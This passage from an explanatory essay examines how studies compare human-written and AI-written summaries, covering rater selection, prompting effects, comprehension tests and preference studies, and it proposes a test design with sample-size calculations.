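| CNNSum | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| SciNews | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| DiverseSumm | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
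| VISTA | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| EurLexSum | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The new summaries did slightly better than the published references on both properties in every dataset. The improvements are small for samples of 24, but they make it unlikely that the human lead was due to something specific to the published references. This is also the fairest part of the study, because people and models had the same task.

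The result for the novels is puzzling, though. According to the prompt, a novel can run to more than 100,000 Chinese characters. Reading 100,000 characters at 500 a minute would take 200 minutes, but the workers had 120 minutes to read the novel and write the synopsis. Raters who wanted to check a synopsis faced the same texts. For the longest novels, writers and raters must have skimmed, so it isn't clear what the scores measure.

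### How far the June 2026 result goes

Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured models because they asked raters for one overall choice, and fluent writing can distract from a lack of content. That cannot be the whole explanation, since human-written summaries also ranked first overall in Liu and colleagues' study. The order of the questions may have mattered, because raters scored informativeness and faithfulness before they ranked the summaries. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues found in 2023 that workers' overall scores depended more on errors when the workers had marked those errors first.

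The choice of raters could also explain part of the conflict. The researchers selected the 167 raters by keeping the fifth of candidates whose judgments were closest to those of five experts, and later excluded anyone who drifted too far from the other raters. This filtering partly explains the study's high agreement (Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.70 throughout). The study is best read as applying expert standards on a large scale, and an unselected group of readers might have ranked the summaries differently.

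The length of the sources probably matters too. When the researchers divided the SciNews papers into three groups by length, the human texts' lead in informativeness, as rated by the models, rose from 0.18 points for the shortest papers to 0.54 for the longest. Earlier studies in which models did better mostly used short news articles, which contain less information to leave out.

The references differ in ways that could help either side. The author of a paper's abstract knows things that the recorded talk may leave out, and official summaries of EU laws come from people whose job is to write them. Length is unlikely to explain the human lead on informativeness, since the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources. A limit of 1,024 tokens may have cut off some machine summaries.

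Most of the prompts told the models not to add anything that was missing from the source, a rule the writers of the published references did not have. But the detailed prompts seem to have helped the models. The researchers tested alternatives on 120 sources and measured the human win rate on each property:

| Instructions to the models | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
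| One sentence asking for a summary | 75% | 74% | 50% |
| Detailed prompt (main study) | 71% | 68% | 42% |
| List the main claims first, then write | 66% | 65% | 42% |
| Write a draft, then correct it | 69% | 64% | 44% |

Better prompting narrowed the gap by several points. Newer models, or a developer who spent months on one kind of summary, could perhaps close it. The researchers collected the summaries between March and May 2026, and OpenAI alone has since released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody appears to have published a reply or repeated the study with newer models.

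GPT-5.4 lost most of these comparisons but matched or beat professionals in 83% of comparisons on GDPval. The two tests use different tasks and graders and treat ties differently, so both results could be right.

### What readers can do with a text

A more direct way to test a practical text is to see whether people can use it. *Intrinsic* tests judge the text itself, and *extrinsic* tests measure how well people do a task with it. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) says intrinsic tests are popular because extrinsic ones are costly. The results of extrinsic tests also depend on the task. *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023) tried three tasks and found summaries more useful for forming an overall judgment of a text than for answering questions about it.

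In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) compared what readers thought of a summary with what they learned from it. They took 50 scientific abstracts with human-written summaries for the public and used a language model to write six more versions of each summary. Then 150 Mechanical Turk workers without medical training rated the summaries and answered multiple-choice questions about the content.

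The workers gave the human and machine summaries similar ratings, but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human ones. Standard readability formulas had scored the machine summaries as easier to read. Some workers were probably careless, but random answers would tend to hide a difference between the summaries, not create one. People who rated a summary higher also tended to answer more questions correctly, but the average ratings didn't show which source had taught readers more.

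Models have done better than people in other tests of this kind. In *Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2023), people read about US Supreme Court cases in either an expert's summary or one that GPT-4 had written at the reading level of a 12- or 13-year-old. Those who read GPT-4's version were better at answering basic questions about the case.

Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) found in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* that readers understood a hospital discharge letter much better when GPT-4 had rewritten it. The researchers wrote a typical letter for an imaginary patient and asked GPT-4 to make it easier to understand. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median score on questions about the letter was 4 out of 5 with GPT-4's version and 2 with the original. Among 791 medical and nursing students,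 who read longer letters, the median was 4 out of 6 with GPT-4's version and 3 with the original. GPT-4's version did not significantly affect whether people could find the date of the next appointment.

In both these studies, GPT-4 had instructions to write for ordinary readers, while the human text followed the conventions of a profession. The results are good evidence that rewriting such texts with a model can help the public, but they don't show that GPT-4 explains things better than a lawyer or doctor with the same instructions. Bert and colleagues also tested only one pair of letters with each group, so the size of the effect could differ for other letters. In Guo and colleagues' study, where the human summaries were also meant for the public, the human versions did better.

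### Preferences and real votes

Outside a test, readers can also behave differently from what a model's developer would expect. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues analysed 1.17 million answers from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit in *Too Good to Be Real?* (September 2026). Because a popular question attracts more votes for all of its answers, they ranked answers to the same question against each other by number of votes. They also asked language models to write answers aimed at four levels of popularity.

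When the models aimed for more votes, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. On the real sites, explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes, while emotional appeal and memorable phrasing had a stronger positive one. The researchers trained a simple program to recognise which machine answers were written to get more votes. Its rankings of real answers by popularity had a correlation of −0.07 with the actual rankings, no better than chance.

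The researchers also asked 100 people to compare machine answers with real ones and say which they would rather like or endorse. They chose the machine answer in 60.4% of 134 comparisons, with a 95% interval of 52% to 68%, although they thought the real answer looked more human in 93% of the comparisons. A developer could report this as a win over human writers on the kind of text the sites publish.

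Nobody posted the machine answers, so they might have attracted more or fewer votes than the real ones. The study shows that the models were poor at judging what earns votes but still won a preference test. To find out whether preferences predict use, researchers would have to publish both kinds of text and compare the responses.

### A better test, with numbers

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model writes better 50-word summaries of local news than professional newsletter writers do. The claim can be tested because it specifies a task and a group of people. The following design would cost far more than a quick crowdsourced comparison, but researchers have already tried all the methods it uses.

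1. *Choose the articles.* The researchers draw 200 new articles at random from those that the newsletter would cover. The model can't have seen summaries of them in training.

2. *Hire several writers.* Twenty professionals each summarise 40 articles, so that each article gets four human summaries. The writers and the model receive the same brief, including the word limit and a description of the readers. At half an hour each, the 800 summaries would take 400 hours to write.

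3. *Add a trivial competitor.* Lead-3, shortened to fit the word limit, also enters the contest. If it beats the professionals, as it beat the references in OpenAI's 2019 test, a win for the model would say little about its writing.

4. *Recruit the right raters.* The raters are 240 subscribers whose judgments played no part in training the model. Each compares ten pairs, with randomised sides and a few control pairs, which gives three judgments on each of the 800 pairs of model and human summaries. Other subscribers judge the pairs with lead-3.

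5. *Ask separate questions.* Raters say which summary is clearer, which is more informative and which they prefer overall. Half give their overall preference first and half give it last, which would show whether the other questions change it.

6. *Mark the errors.* Two trained checkers compare every summary with its article and mark each unsupported statement, without knowing who wrote it. A third settles their disagreements.

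7. *Test the readers.* Another 300 subscribers read ten summaries each, all by the model or all by people, and answer questions about the news.

The form in step 5 could follow the one in *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), where raters compared models on five qualities. For each quality, they chose "A is better", "B is better", "both are good" or "both are bad", and explained their choice in writing. Separate questions are useful because the answers often conflict. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians judged 92% of other clinicians' summaries of patient records to be free of superfluous content, but only 41% of AI summaries. Yet they rated the AI summaries better at including everything important, and were more willing to use them without edits.

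The questions in step 7 should come from someone who has read the articles but none of the summaries. In the Harwick example, a reader of Summary A could say when residents can suggest a replacement for the pool, and a reader of Summary B could say how many children take lessons there. Someone who had seen the summaries could decide the winner by choosing one question over the other.

### How many writers, raters and readers

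For a win rate, a rough formula gives the number of independent judgments needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*²,

where *d* is the distance of the true win rate from one half. A true rate of 60% requires about 196 judgments and one of 55% requires 784.

The 2,400 judgments in this design are not independent, because each article receives 12 and each rater makes 10. If the correlation is 0.15 between judgments of the same article and 0.05 between judgments by the same rater, the variance is about 1 + 11 × 0.15 + 9 × 0.05 = 3.1 times as large as it would be if the judgments were independent. The test is then about as informative as 774 independent judgments, with a standard error of 1.8 points.

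That would be enough to compare the model with these 20 writers, but the claim is about professional newsletter writers in general. If the model's true win rate varies between writers with a standard deviation of 10 points, sampling only 20 of them adds a standard error of 10/√20 = 2.2 points. The combined standard error is then about 2.9 points, so the model would need to win about 56% of comparisons to show that it beats the average professional.

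If five writers each wrote 160 summaries, the total would be the same, but the combined standard error would rise to 4.8 points and the model would need about 60%. Hiring more writers for fewer articles each is therefore a better use of the money. Many studies instead collect thousands of judgments on the work of a handful of people.

Comparing rates of rare errors takes a larger sample. If 5% of one side's summaries contained an error and 10% of the other's did, the checkers would need about 430 summaries from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The model could summarise another 230 articles at little cost, but someone would still have to check the summaries.

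For the reading test, Bert and colleagues' calculation is a useful guide. They wanted to detect a difference of half a point on a five-point score with a standard deviation of 1.5. The number of readers needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5² / 0.5² = 141,

which they rounded up to 150. Their readers all saw the same letter, whereas the newsletter readers would see summaries of many articles, so the result would depend less on any one text.

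To show that the model writes better than the best professionals, the researchers need a second round of comparisons. The three writers with the best results in the first round may have been partly lucky, so the researchers should compare them with the model on 100 new articles instead of reusing the old scores. If the model still beats each of them, the developer can claim that the model writes better than the best of 20 professionals at this task.

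The newsletter could then send a random half of its subscribers the model's summaries and the other half the professionals' for two months, and count how many in each group cancel. Detecting a rise in cancellations from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 subscribers in each group. Subscribers would also notice if the model began every summary the same way.

The developer should decide before the test how it will treat mixed results. A model might win 62% of comparisons but make twice as many errors as the professionals. The editor of a local newsletter could then reasonably refuse to use the model, though the developer could still say that subscribers prefer the model's summaries. If the model wins, makes no more errors and leaves readers at least as well informed, the developer has good evidence that it writes better short news summaries than the average professional given half an hour for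 each.
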